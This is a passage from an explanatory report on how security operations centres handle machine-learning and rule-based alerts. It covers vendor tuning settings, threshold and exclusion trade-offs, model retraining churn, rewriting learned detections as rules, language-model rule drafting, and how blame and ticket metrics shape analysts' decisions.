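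The researchers had explained the anomaly score beforehand, but in the group discussion the next day only one analyst claimed to understand how Situ calculated it. That analyst found the most attacker actions with Situ and had the lowest share of false findings. This fits the researchers' view that anomaly scores require more understanding than file verdicts, though it is one person's result.

The usability averages are less reliable than they look. Oesch and colleagues recalculated each average six times, leaving out a different analyst each time, and concluded from the similar results that more participants would not change the averages much. But the individual ratings, which can be worked out from those recalculated averages, ranged from 22.5 to 90 for the file scanner and from 35 to 82.5 for Situ. Another six analysts might well have preferred the commercial product. The finding that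 experience made no difference is uncertain for the same reason.

The analysts were also keen to use both tools at work despite their complaints, so an analyst can distrust a tool's score and still want to use the tool.

Research since the 2020 Navy study has broadened its question more than repeated its test. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), which had funding from the same Navy command, is about software that automates a SOC's responses. Mink and colleagues cite the Navy study as a starting point for their interviews. They showed practitioners sample explanations of a verdict, including a confidence percentage, and some worried that such explanations could overload or mislead analysts.

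### Settings in current products

Most vendors offer ways to change how many alerts a product raises, or which ones. The table compares some current products.

| Product | What the customer can change | What stays with the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon | Sensitivity levels, exclusions, timing of many updates | Measurements, weights and training |
| Microsoft Defender Antivirus | Blocking level, up to blocking every unknown program | The thresholds behind each level |
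| Microsoft Sentinel anomaly rules | Threshold and other parameters, in one copy of each rule | The original rule and the learning method |
| Microsoft Sentinel Fusion | Whether it runs | The detection logic |
| Darktrace | Which alerts reach other systems; the customer's own models | The learning behind the anomaly score |
| Splunk's prebuilt searches | The search text | In some cases, how the model inside the search was made |

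CrowdStrike's *prevention_policy_windows*, a reference page for Windows settings, lists separate machine-learning levels for raising alerts and for blocking. CrowdStrike's *How to Prevent Malware Infections with Falcon Endpoint Protection* gives the example of choosing "Aggressive" for alerts, to flag anything slightly suspicious, and "Cautious" for blocking, to stop only files that the model classifies as malicious with very high confidence. This is sensible because a wrong alert takes some of an analyst's time, while a wrong block can halt a business. The settings do not let a customer inspect or alter the measurements behind a score.

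Microsoft's antivirus levels also have names instead of numbers. Tenable's *Select cloud protection level* reproduces Microsoft's policy text, which warns of a "greater chance of false positives" at the high level but gives no rate. A customer has to try the setting to learn how many more false positives it causes. At the top level, Microsoft blocks all unknown programs, so a new in-house program would be blocked even if it looked harmless.

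Customers can see and change some detections in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, more than others. The most common are scheduled rules, whose full query a customer can read and edit. Anomaly rules learn a baseline of normal behavior, and a customer can make one copy of each rule, change the copy's threshold and run it in test mode beside the original. Each anomaly also includes a field that gives the reasons for it. Fusion uses machine learning to combine weak alerts from several products into one incident, and Microsoft says its logic is "hidden and therefore not customizable."

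According to Fortinet, whose software connects to Darktrace, a Darktrace customer can list every model and its component parts, including custom and disabled models. The list shows what a model checks, though not necessarily why one event scored higher than another. Elastic describes filters that forward only alerts above a minimum score or priority. These filters reduce the number of alerts in the SIEM but don't change how Darktrace scores events.

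With Splunk, another SIEM, a customer may be able to read a detection and still not understand it. On the company's forum, a user called lily asked how a model in one of Splunk's prebuilt searches was made and whether it could be inspected. Another user posted the full text of a similar search, which applies two stored models to counts of network traffic and raises an alert if either count is an outlier at the "extreme" level. That user had looked for the models but couldn't find them. They may be somewhere in Splunk's documentation, but the search text doesn't define "extreme".

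Analysts' decisions can also feed back into a product. Microsoft uses a customer's past responses to incidents to recommend changes to Sentinel's rules, and the customer decides whether to adopt them. Another Sentinel feature summarizes related log events in plain language, and Microsoft says it does not train this feature on individual customers' data. One SOC's overrides may therefore never reach the vendor's model, although Microsoft says its engineers may revise the rules if several customers report the same problem.

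Closing alerts can affect a score more directly. Microsoft's *Configure advanced features in Defender for Endpoint* warns that automatically resolving alerts may change a computer's risk level, because the product calculates that level from active alerts. A low level may therefore mean that nothing happened or that the alerts were closed.

### What a higher threshold costs

In the running example, the detector catches 95 of 100 attacks a day and produces about 1,000 false alerts. Suppose the customer raises the threshold, and the detector then catches 80 attacks and produces 500 false alerts.

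| | Original threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 95 | 80 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 500 |
| Alerts opened for each attack found | about 12 | about 7 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 13.8% |

The analysts have far less to do, and a larger share of their alerts is real. But the detector misses four times as many attacks as before, an increase of 15 a day. The team avoids about 33 false alerts for each additional missed attack. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 15 attacks could do, which the score doesn't show.

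The effect of raising the threshold also depends on whether the team could have handled the longer queue. If analysts had time for only 580 of the original 1,095 alerts and chose them at random, they would find about 50 attacks. With the higher threshold, they would find 80. An understaffed SOC may therefore catch more attacks with a less sensitive setting.

The team could get the same result without raising the threshold by working through the original queue from the highest score down, since the first 580 alerts would be the same ones. The other 515 would remain on record for use in any later investigation. This works only if the product shows the score along with the verdict and managers accept a queue that never empties.

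### What an exclusion hides

A threshold applies everywhere, whereas an exclusion covers only particular files, folders or behavior. If 200 of the 1,000 false alerts come from a folder where developers build new programs, excluding that folder cuts the false alerts to 800 and raises precision to 10.6 percent. If no attacker has used the folder, the detector still finds 95 attacks a day, so the exclusion appears to do no harm.

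Excluding a folder creates a place where the detector can't raise an alert. Even a file that scores 100 goes unreported there, whereas with a higher threshold an obviously malicious file would still score above the cutoff. The SOC's precision figure won't reflect these missed files.

SonicWall's *CrowdStrike (CS): Exclusions*, a guide for customers of a managed provider, describes how much each type of exclusion hides. Machine-learning exclusions stop detections based on a file's contents, but the product still logs the activity, so an analyst could find an attack later by searching. A sensor visibility exclusion also stops most of the logging. CrowdStrike's *sensor_visibility_exclusion* warns that attacks in the excluded paths "will not be recorded, detected, or prevented." The product stores who created the exclusion and when, but the page lists no setting for an expiry date, so the gap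 lasts until someone removes the exclusion.

SonicWall recommends excluding a single program instead of a folder, and not excluding general-purpose tools such as Python, which attackers also use. But broad exclusions are easy to write. The sample in CrowdStrike's *ml_file_path_exclusion* covers everything in a build folder on all of a customer's computers. It is only meant to show the format, but anyone who copies it will have the same gap as the developers above.

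Some software makers ask customers to add exclusions before any false alerts occur. Swif recommends one for all Windows files signed with its certificate, partly because it keeps working after updates. That saves work, but it also extends trust to files that nobody has seen yet. In the 3CX compromise, the attackers' code arrived in an ordinary signed update. A customer with such an exclusion for 3CX would have lost the machine-learning alerts on any tampered files that carried the signature. Alerts about the app's behavior would still have appeared, since CrowdStrike requires a separate exclusion for those.

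### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors have to retrain their models because attacks change. Cisco acknowledges that customers may start using a new version "suddenly, and without knowing it," and that a more aggressive version can break workflows that were fine a few hours earlier. In its example, a setting flags one harmless request in 1,000 before retraining and one in 200 afterward. With that change, the detector in the running example would produce about 5,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000, even though nobody in the SOC had changed anything.

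Cisco's fixed scale is meant to prevent this by keeping the false-positive rate the same from one version to the next, but the false alerts may still fall on different files. CrowdStrike illustrated the problem in 2025 with ten clean files and a threshold that flags one of them. If the new model flags a different file, the rate is still 10 percent, but the customer now has an alert about a file the old model had cleared. CrowdStrike calls this a "surprise" false positive and says it damages customers' confidence. Its researchers changed the training method to penalize such reversals, which reduced them from 32 to 26 in one experiment and from 59 to 53 in a larger one.

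An update that makes a model more accurate can still give analysts reason to distrust it. *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* (Krisiloff, 2019) describes a test at FireEye, the company whose product raised the alert at Target. Krisiloff trained a model on a public collection of Windows programs, then retrained it with the errors it had made on newer files. Accuracy rose from 99.10 to 99.33 percent, but the new model made 246 errors that the old one had not. The update was still a clear improvement overall, since it must also have corrected about 700 old errors, but an analyst who met one of the 246 would have had reason to think the product had become worse. Adding new trees to the old model instead reduced the new errors to 113, with slightly higher accuracy.

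Verdicts can also change without a new model. CrowdStrike runs its models on data from files found on many customers' computers and corrects the false detections it finds from its cloud. A program that exists at only one company is unlikely to be common enough for this check, so its false alerts may last until the customer reports them or adds an exclusion.

Customers can delay some of these changes. The models that run on a customer's own computers are part of CrowdStrike's sensor software and are not updated from the cloud, so a customer can delay changes to them by staying on an older sensor version. According to Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, however, CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the latest for coverage under its breach warranty. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy* lets customers delay four other categories of content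 updates by up to 72 hours or stay on a chosen version, but none of these categories covers the models in CrowdStrike's cloud.

In Sentinel, an active anomaly rule keeps its version until someone recreates it, so the customer controls when it changes. Fusion customers have less choice. After March 31, 2027, Microsoft will support Sentinel only in its Defender portal, where the Fusion rule is not available and another Microsoft product creates the incidents.

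### Arguments over secrecy

Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their models secret, since competitors could copy them. CrowdStrike's labeled collection grows by tens of millions of files every training cycle, and publishing a model would reveal some of what the company learned from those files. Patents offer only partial protection. Mace, Zhai and Liu (2022), three Microsoft employees, describe Fusion's algorithms as patented. A patent discloses a method, but the trained model can remain secret.

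Secrecy also makes both models and signatures harder to evade. An attacker who had the model could alter a malicious file repeatedly until its score fell below the threshold, without any defender noticing the attempts. But attackers don't always need the model's details to evade it. CrowdStrike has offered its engine on VirusTotal since 2016, so anyone can submit a file and see its score, at the risk of alerting the security companies that receive VirusTotal's samples. An attacker who obtains a copy of the product can test files against the models that run on customers' computers. Secrecy therefore slows attackers down more than it stops them, and it probably protects cloud models better than those on customers' computers.

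Customers who object to opaque alerts rarely need the whole model. The Navy analyst who questioned the 100 percent confidence level thought the file scanner seemed accurate, but wanted to know why it flagged a file as malicious. Sentinel's anomaly rules give reasons for each anomaly but don't disclose the learning method. Attackers could also learn from these reasons by setting off alerts on their own copy, but they would learn much less than from the full model, and analysts would have reasons they could check.

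Some vendors publish their detection logic anyway. Anyone with access to Sentinel, including attackers, can read its scheduled rules, and Microsoft evidently accepts that risk for its most common type of detection. Customers can change a rule's conditions or thresholds, so an attacker who has studied the published rule doesn't know exactly which version is running.

Secrecy can extend beyond the model to the product's name. A non-disclosure agreement prevented Oesch and colleagues from naming the commercial file scanner they evaluated, so buyers can't tell which product received the lower usability rating and always reported 100 percent confidence. The risks of copying and evasion don't justify withholding the name.

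Publishing the logic doesn't guarantee that analysts will understand it. Mink's interviewees did not consistently find rules easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when a rule was complex or someone else had written it.

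## Why detection engineers rewrite learned detections as rules

A SOC that cannot correct a vendor's model can still write its own rule for the attacks the model has found. This work usually falls to detection engineers, who write, test and maintain the logic that raises alerts. An engineer looks for what the flagged attacks had in common and turns it into a condition that colleagues can read and change. Researchers have studied rule writing in general more closely than this conversion, so it isn't clear how often a SOC's rules start from a model's verdict.

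### From flagged cases to a rule

Suppose a learned detector flags 40 events on an organization's laptops in three months, and investigations show that 12 were attacks and 28 were harmless. The engineer collects the records of all 40, because the harmless ones show what the rule must not flag.

Next, the engineer looks for behavior that the attacks shared and the logs record. In nine of the 12 attacks, someone opened a Word or Excel file, the Office program started a script interpreter such as PowerShell, and the script contacted a domain that nobody in the organization had contacted before. The model may have flagged these events for other reasons, such as random-looking data in the file. The rule doesn't have to reproduce those reasons because it describes the attacks rather than the model.

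The choice of language depends on what the attacks shared. YARA describes patterns inside files, so it suits attacks that reuse the same malicious code. Sigma describes events in logs. An ordinary Sigma rule tests one log record at a time, and here the program start and the network connection are separate records, so the engineer needs a SIEM query or a correlation rule that links them. In plain pseudocode, the finished rule is:

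```
WHEN a program P starts
IF   Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook started P
AND  P is PowerShell or another script interpreter
AND  P connects to a domain D within 5 minutes
AND  no computer here contacted D in the previous 30 days
AND  NOT (P runs the finance team's exchange-rate script
          AND D belongs to the exchange-rate supplier)
THEN raise an alert with the user, document, command and D
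```

The engineer added the exclusion after testing a first draft on the same three months of logs. The draft raised 30 alerts, nine for the attacks and 21 for harmless activity. Eighteen of the harmless ones came from a finance spreadsheet whose script fetches exchange rates from a supplier that keeps changing its web addresses. The exclusion applies only when that script contacts that supplier, so the script would still raise an alert if it contacted anyone else.

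| | Model | First draft of the rule | Rule with the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts in three months | 40 | 30 | 12 |
| Attacks found | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 30% | 30% | 75% |

This test is biased in the rule's favor because the engineer wrote the rule from those nine attacks, so it was bound to find them. Only testing it on later attacks can measure how well it works.

Before deployment, the engineer also has to find out how many alerts the rule will raise on live traffic. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals at nine organizations who write or revise rules for network monitoring. Every organization that wrote its own rules tested them on real traffic first. An incident responder at a managed provider described a purchased rule that treated any use of SMB1, an outdated file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Many companies still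 used SMB1 legitimately, and when the provider deployed the rule, "it broke everything." A colleague said a flood of alerts can also take down the database behind the SOC's tools.

Engineers keep tuning rules after deployment as they see how the rules perform in a real environment, which can take years, according to NCC Group's *Ruling the rules*. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules in the public Sigma and Splunk collections. One Splunk rule, from late 2021, looks for certain Windows system programs starting PowerShell, which can mean an attacker is moving between computers. Its maintainers left the logic unchanged for ten quarters, then excluded Microsoft's software-deployment agent, which starts PowerShell for legitimate reasons. In early 2026 they also excluded some routine activity by Windows services.

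The engineer can retire the rule when it is no longer needed, for instance after the organization blocks office programs from starting script interpreters.

### Attacks that the rule misses

The model in the example also caught three attacks that the rule misses. The engineer could widen the rule to cover them, but each change would make it flag more harmless activity.

| Attack | Condition that fails | Harmless activity a wider rule would flag |
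|---|---|---|
| The document set up a scheduled task, and Windows ran the script an hour later | An office program started the script | Scheduled scripts that contact a new domain |
| The document's own macro downloaded the malware | A script interpreter ran | Office add-ins that contact a new domain |
| The script fetched the malware from a popular file-sharing service | The domain was new | Office scripts that use the service for work |

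A model that adds up many weak signs can still score an event highly when one sign is missing, whereas this rule requires all of its conditions. But the rule would catch an attack that the model scored below its threshold, as long as the attacker's script behaved the same way.

Detection engineers are used to balancing false positives against missed attacks. A senior researcher at a security provider told Vermeer and colleagues that a rule should be specific enough to prevent false positives, but not so specific that it misses variants of the same malware. An incident responder described looking for a pattern common to web shells, the scripts attackers leave on web servers to control them, so that one rule could cover "maybe 80%" of these scripts.

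### The appeal of a rule

The alert in the example lists the document, the command and the domain, so the analyst knows what to check, while the original verdict may have been only a score.

A rule also gives the same answer for the same records until someone edits it. A red teamer, who tests an organization's defenses by attacking them, said about language models in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." A language model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, but many other learned detectors are as consistent as a rule until the vendor updates the model.

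Rules are also faster to repair. An engineer told Mink and colleagues that "you can always add another clause to the rule," whereas correcting a model takes a lot of data about the specific case and then retraining. A manager talked of needing 1,000 samples. A researcher described using a simple rule as a fast defense against a new threat before developing a longer-term solution, so a rule may come before a learned detection as well as after one.

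These are opinions, and Mink and colleagues did not time any repairs. The engineer had one year of experience and knew only rule-based tools. A SOC can quickly silence a model's false alert with an exclusion, so the advantage of a rule is that engineers can correct its logic.

Public records support the claim about speed, but they also show the risks of quick edits. Long and Evans found 383 cases in which Sigma maintainers changed a rule's structure and then restored it in the very next version, 45 percent of them within 24 hours. In a Splunk rule about the misuse of Amazon cloud access keys, one edit accidentally reversed a condition and another, two years later, inserted a stray word. The maintainers corrected both errors, but until then an analyst relying on the rule would have had a broken detection.

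The estimate that rules handle over 90 percent of detection in industry came from the researcher who favored quick rules and had two years of experience. Nobody could check that impression without knowing how many attacks both methods miss, and the rest could include the most damaging attacks.

Rules also make it easier to answer clients' questions. The senior researcher in Vermeer's study said that when an attack reaches the news, clients ask, "do you have coverage for SolarWinds?" (SolarWinds makes network management software that attackers tampered with in 2020.) A provider with a rule for that attack can name the rule and show its test results, while one that relies on a model would have to find samples of the attack and run them through the model. The rule could still miss a variant of the attack.

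### A signature against an explained model

Software can also list the features that most influenced a model's verdict, which might give analysts reasons without any rewriting. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC and asked them to compare such explanations with a signature.

The researchers wrote the signature for Suricata, an open-source program that checks network traffic. The signature raised an alert when one address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second, a sign that someone is scanning for a way in. Participants saw this alert and the signature's full text. They also saw an alert from a neural network that the researchers had trained on similar scouting activity. They saw the network's alert alone, with an explanation from a method called LIME, and with one from another method, SHAP.

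LIME runs the model many times on slightly altered versions of the input and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP estimates how much each feature adds to the score by replacing values with random ones and averaging the change in the model's output. Participants saw the three most influential features from each method. The top feature in the SHAP example was an unusual value in the protocol field.

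The participants found the signature detailed and easy to understand, but strict in what it could detect. They thought the learned alert gave a better overview of the data, and one said its explanations showed features "I never would have thought of checking." But they did not think it gave them enough explanation or control to make a decision, and they couldn't see how to influence the model's future predictions. They saw no time advantage in either kind of alert, and thought the learned one required more knowledge.

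Many participants also wanted to know more about the model itself than SHAP and LIME could show. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide as much of the machine learning as possible. The analysts' interest makes sense, because a list of features explains a single verdict but doesn't show when the model tends to be wrong.

The study recorded only participants' opinions, not how quickly or accurately they handled the alerts. All of them came from one SOC, and most were already used to signatures. The signature was unusually easy to read because it had a single purpose and was newly written.

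### Rules that nobody can explain

The manager who talked about needing 1,000 samples told Mink and colleagues that when a signature is unclear, people immediately ask, "Who wrote the signature?" and go to find that person.

A rule's text gives its conditions but not necessarily the author's reasons for choosing them. In the example above, a new analyst could see the five-minute limit but couldn't tell whether it came from the nine attacks or was a guess. Before extending it to an hour, the analyst would have to ask the engineer or test the change on old logs. A comment explaining the limit would help. Better documentation of rules, such as a history of changes and past actions, was the improvement Vermeer's interviewees mentioned most often (six of 17).

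An analyst who understands every condition in a rule may still not know how reliable the rule is. One analyst told Vermeer and colleagues that it is very hard to tell a good rule from a bad one without testing it on real traffic. The researcher who estimated 90 percent coverage said that checking someone else's YARA rule means looking for false positives in historical data, which is "basically the same process" as checking a model. A readable rule is still easier to correct once testing has found a problem.

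Researchers have tried to turn some of this craft into guidance. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examines a managed provider's network rules and identifies six design principles, refined in interviews with experienced rule designers.

### How SOCs judge their rules

Vermeer and colleagues recorded what their interviewees looked for in a rule or a collection of rules.

| Criterion | Interviewees who raised it (of 17) |
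|---|---|
| How specific the rule is to the threat | 17 |
| Total number of alerts | 17 |
| Number of false positives | 16 |
| Coverage of threats by the whole collection | 15 |
| Missed attacks | 3 |

An analyst at one provider said the team tested new rules on the networks of several of its biggest customers. If a rule raised no alerts there, they assumed it was well written and put it into production. This test keeps out rules that would flood the SOC with alerts, but it would also pass a rule that can never match because of a typo. The engineer in the example can catch that error by checking the rule against the nine known attacks in the old logs.

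Under these criteria, the rewritten rule would look like a success. It cuts 40 alerts to 12 and more than doubles precision, and few of the people Vermeer interviewed would worry about the three attacks it no longer catches. They rarely hear about missed attacks, so they have little experience to help them correct a rule that is too narrow. They do make exceptions for serious threats. One incident responder would accept a rule that is wrong half the time if it caught truly malicious behavior early.

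Most of the organizations also used purchased or free rules, and all that did complained about the noise. A customer may be able to read such a rule but lose any correction to it when the vendor next updates it. Often the customer can only leave the rule on or switch it off. One analyst found malicious addresses three or four years out of date in a paid collection.

None of the interviewees proposed replacing rules with machine learning as an important improvement, though one senior analyst wanted the field to move toward statistical models and AI. The interviews ended in March 2022. The study recruited people who write rules for their work, so data scientists might have answered differently.

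### How long rules and models last

The manager who described hunting for a rule's author estimated that even signatures written by the best people last no more than 30 to 90 days, while a model lasts 90 to 120 days, or perhaps six months. The manager said the main difference was that rules need an "army of analysts" to keep them up to date.

Long and Evans's records give a more varied picture of how long rules last:

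| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the study | 4,204 | 2,655 |
| Rules whose logic changed at least once | 56% | 56% |
| Median time to the first change, if there was one | 61 days | 147 days |
| Rules at least three years old whose logic never changed | 33% | 38% |
| Rules deleted by April 2026 | 7% | 13% |

The median for Sigma falls within the manager's range, but many rules go unchanged for years and maintainers delete few of them. The two sources may be describing different kinds of rules. A signature for one malware family can stop working when the attackers release a new version, whereas a rule about behavior, such as an office program starting PowerShell, may stay useful for much longer. Maintainers can also leave a rule in a public collection after it has stopped catching anything, so these records may overstate how long rules work.

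Revised rules don't always settle into a final form. Long and Evans used GPT-5 to classify the purpose of each change and checked its answers against their own structural analysis. In Sigma, 41 percent of changes widened a rule's coverage and 30 percent reduced false positives. Over a quarter of the revised rules in each collection underwent both kinds of change at different times. The maintainers of one Splunk rule, which detects new administrator accounts, switched between a broad version that fired on either of two events and a narrow version that required both. Long and Evans suggest that such reversals continue partly because maintainers don't learn which version works better in practice.

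SOCs also disagree about when to retire a rule. Of the seven organizations in Vermeer's study that tailored their coverage to a particular network, five removed rules that the network no longer needed, which was easy because their collections were small. Others kept old rules for severe threats in case those threats came back.

### Using rules and models together

Ten of Mink's 18 participants used both rules and machine learning. Mink and colleagues propose connecting the two more closely. Analysts would write the first rules, a model would search historical data for more, and the analysts would review its suggestions. They describe this as a direction for research and did not build it.

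One organization in Vermeer's study was investing in machine learning but used it mostly in standardized environments such as point-of-sale systems, where normal activity varies less. Most of its clients still subscribed to its signature-based service.

In the worked example, the simplest combination is to keep the model running beside the new rule. The rule handles the common attack, and the model continues to find attacks that could lead to further rules. But the model then looks worse, even though it hasn't changed. Once the rule accounts for nine of the 12 attacks, only three of the model's other 30 or so verdicts are attacks, so their precision is about 10 percent, down from 30. Analysts who see only those verdicts have more reason to doubt the model. A SOC that switched it off for that reason would miss the three attacks and lose its source of new leads.

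### Rules drafted by language models

One security engineer in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* called writing rules "labor-intensive." Another tried drafting them with a language model and found that it mixed things up because it lacked specific knowledge of the products involved.

One response is to train a model on existing rules. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained a small language model that an organization can run on its own computers, using examples from 3,635 public Sigma rules. They tested it on 188 rule-writing tasks drawn from rules not used in training. It scored 8.17 overall, compared with 7.88 for the best general-purpose model in the test and 4.61 for the same model without the extra training. Several general-purpose models wrote correctly formatted rules with weak detection logic, so correct syntax is poor evidence that a draft will work.

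The test was easier than an engineer's job because each task included hints from the original rule, such as its field names and some of the values it matched. In the example above, finding those details is most of the work. The score also measures the rule's text, not its performance on logs. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to check each draft against the local logs, run it on historical data, tune its exclusions and send it for review.

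*From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSigma, a system that turns written reports about attacks into Sigma rules. AutoSigma fills gaps in a report from public databases of attack techniques and software flaws, then breaks the attack into steps. For each step, it finds the most similar existing Sigma rule to use as a template. One language model drafts a rule from the template and another criticizes it, repeating until the draft passes. In tests on security blogs and on reports about three hacking groups, AutoSigma's rules did better on validity and relevance than those of competing systems. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues contrast it with LLMCloudHunter, a 2025 system that writes rules from reports about cloud attacks but doesn't validate them.

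AutoSigma could help with threats that have no rule yet. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues cite a finding that only 60 of 193 attack patterns in a standard catalog had a Sigma rule. But neither system starts from events that a learned detector has flagged. To automate the conversion in the example, a language model would need the logs of the 40 events, the analysts' decisions about them, and information about the finance team's spreadsheet.

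Making rules easier to draft also gives the SOC more rules to test and maintain. One SOC in Vermeer's study could process about 300 alerts a day and already received almost that many from a commercial rule collection alone. More rules would help that team only if they were very precise or if it switched off others.

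## Blame, performance targets and defensive handling of alerts

When an analyst closes an alert, the ticket usually records their name and the time, whether the alert came from a vendor's model or a colleague's rule. If the alert turns out to have marked the start of an attack, investigators can see who closed it. Analysts therefore have personal reasons to prefer one response over another, and these don't always match the organization's interests.

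### The personal cost of a wrong decision

Suppose a product labels an event "malicious" without giving a reason. The analyst can accept the verdict and escalate the alert, or override it and close the ticket. The table below is an analysis of the incentives, not a finding from a study, and its last column is a guess to test against the evidence.

| Analyst's decision | Verdict | Who suffers | Record that remains | Likely target of blame |
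|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Right | The attack's victims, but less than if it had continued | A confirmed incident, with the alert and the response | Nobody in the SOC |
| Accepts | Wrong | People who lose working time or access to a blocked machine | A complaint and a ticket marked as a false positive | Mostly the product |
| Overrides | Right | The organization and the people whose data it holds | The product's warning, followed by the analyst's decision to close it | The analyst and the SOC |
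| Overrides | Wrong | Nobody | A closed ticket that nobody is likely to reopen | Nobody |

Overriding a correct verdict leaves the most damaging record. Someone who reads the ticket after a breach already knows the warning was real, and may not look at the hundreds of similar alerts the analyst rightly closed that month. Overriding a wrong verdict saves trouble but earns little credit, because nothing happens afterward.

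A "benign" verdict creates a similar imbalance. An analyst who accepts a wrong one can blame the product, while an analyst who overrides a correct one has only used up time.

Agreeing with the product is therefore usually the safer choice for the analyst, but few SOCs could treat every alert as real. In the running example, about 1,000 of the 1,095 alerts a day are false. An analyst who can't tell which are real, and has no time to find out, can limit the personal risk by escalating everything, which passes the decision to a senior colleague or a customer. The analyst can also close alerts quickly with a stock reason such as "known false positive," which keeps the queue moving and makes each ticket look complete.

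A simple calculation shows when each habit pays. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real and *c* the personal cost of a needless escalation, such as an annoyed colleague. Let *M* be the personal cost of taking the blame for a missed attack, and *d* the chance that someone traces the missed attack back to the analyst. Escalating is safer for the analyst when:

p × d × M > (1 − p) × c

With 95 real alerts and 1,000 false ones, escalating is better for the analyst only if *d × M* is more than about 10.5 times *c*. If blame for a breach is 50 times as bad as annoying a colleague (an invented figure), an analyst acting in their own interest should escalate every alert when *d* is above about 21 percent and close every alert when it is below. The calculation leaves out the harm to the organization. The same person could therefore escalate everything in a job where a customer reviews each incident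 and close everything in a job where nobody does.

The calculation assumes that the analyst can't distinguish real alerts from false ones, which comes closest to being true for opaque detections. When a quick check can show whether an alert is real, the analyst can escalate the real alerts and close the rest, so neither habit is necessary.

### Alerts passed on to be safe

The best evidence for over-escalation comes from managed providers. One engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are "afraid not to raise" alerts with the customer and do so "to be on the safe side." Citing four interviewees, the researchers attribute this to a fear of appearing incompetent or incurring fines. One of the four is the security chief of an in-house SOC, so the pressure may also exist outside managed providers.

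The evidence about fines is weaker than that summary suggests. The engineer quoted on the subject said that security teams exist above all to maintain availability, because fines start when a customer's service is unavailable. That is a reason to avoid shutting down a customer's server, but only indirectly a reason to report more alerts. The engineer was also describing colleagues, and the study did not count how many alerts anyone passed on.

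Customers pay providers to filter alerts, so over-escalation defeats much of the purpose of hiring one. If a provider forwarded all 1,095 alerts in the running example, the customer would have to find the 95 real ones. A manager at another provider reviews past tickets with customers to see which alerts they care about, and said that some reply, "[We] sort of want to know about this but we sort of don't."

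Forwarding alerts out of caution can also make the product that raised them look worse. The engineer said that customers call an alert a false positive when they already know about the activity in it.

A provider's contract may encourage the habit too. An analyst in an outsourced SOC told Kokulu and colleagues that the team responds quickly at first, but that final resolution depends on the customer's capabilities. If the provider measures only its own part, the measured time ends when it passes the alert on.

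### Ticket counts and response times

Researchers know about ticket targets partly because some of them worked in SOCs. Sundaramurthy and colleagues used anthropological methods, taking part in the daily work as well as asking about it. Working alongside analysts lets a researcher see habits they might not admit to in an interview. The team's study of burnout covered six months in a company's SOC, and all their fieldwork, including in university SOCs, lasted about three and a half years. But they worked in only a few SOCs, in the 2010s, before analysts had language models.

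Alahmadi and colleagues cite this work as finding that some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close in a day, and add that this puts analysts under constant pressure. Under such a target, an analyst who spends 20 minutes checking one opaque alert falls several tickets behind, even if the check was the right thing to do.

*Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity*, a summary of the fieldwork, describes a SOC as a system of contradictions. A SOC has to detect and stop attacks but also show managers a return on their investment. Closed tickets are easier to count than prevented attacks. The summary also notes that standard procedures both guide and restrict analysts.

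In the burnout model, which Microsoft explains in a post for security teams, analysts need skills, empowerment (the freedom to act on their own judgment), creativity in dealing with unfamiliar problems, and growth in their abilities. Each affects the others. Managers give little freedom to analysts whose skills they doubt, and analysts who only repeat fixed steps have little chance to improve. Analysts caught in this cycle are less able to override a verdict, because doing so takes both skill and permission to depart from procedure. The model also includes metrics, which affect how management sees the SOC and therefore its budget.

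The researchers built tools for the SOCs where they worked, and analysts adopted only some of them. The team concluded that a new tool succeeds only if it resolves a conflict between the people involved, such as analysts who want interesting work and managers who want measurable efficiency. This could hinder tools that explain verdicts. If analysts spend longer on each alert because they have reasons to examine, a manager who counts tickets may conclude that the tool has slowed them down.

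Kokulu and colleagues compared the complaints of analysts and managers directly. The percentages are shares of those who answered each question.

| Complaint | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metrics are ineffective | 50% | 10% |
| The SOC responds too slowly | 20% | 50% |
| There is too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Tools malfunction | 38% | 67% |

There were so few participants that one person's answer can change a figure by ten points or more. The pattern still makes sense, because managers are responsible for the SOC's speed and analysts have their own work measured.

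All the managers used both numerical and qualitative measures, but mostly numerical ones, such as tickets per analyst, tickets created and resolved, and the average time to respond to or close an incident. One manager's team had 30 minutes to deal with the most urgent attacks, 60 and 120 minutes for the next two levels, and one or two days for the rest. The team met these targets 87 percent of the time, but the manager was dissatisfied and named automation as the solution.

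An analyst called the number of events a useless metric because it includes false positives and serves "to make it seem like your SOC is improving." Managers also had doubts, despite the 10 percent in the table. One said metrics that show numbers instead of impact are generally not very effective. Another manager's SOC hands incidents to other teams after detecting them, so its closing times partly reflect those teams' work.

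These interviews show that analysts resent the metrics, but not that the metrics lead them to close alerts carelessly. No study described here compared SOCs with and without ticket targets. There is even less evidence that analysts give stock reasons. Moosmann's analysts often gave weak explanations, but they were working against a time limit, not a ticket quota. Over-escalation is the better documented of the two habits, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one engineer's account.

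### The Interserve and Capita fines

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has fined two companies partly for how they handled warnings from security software. Its notices give far more detail than most accounts of ignored alerts.

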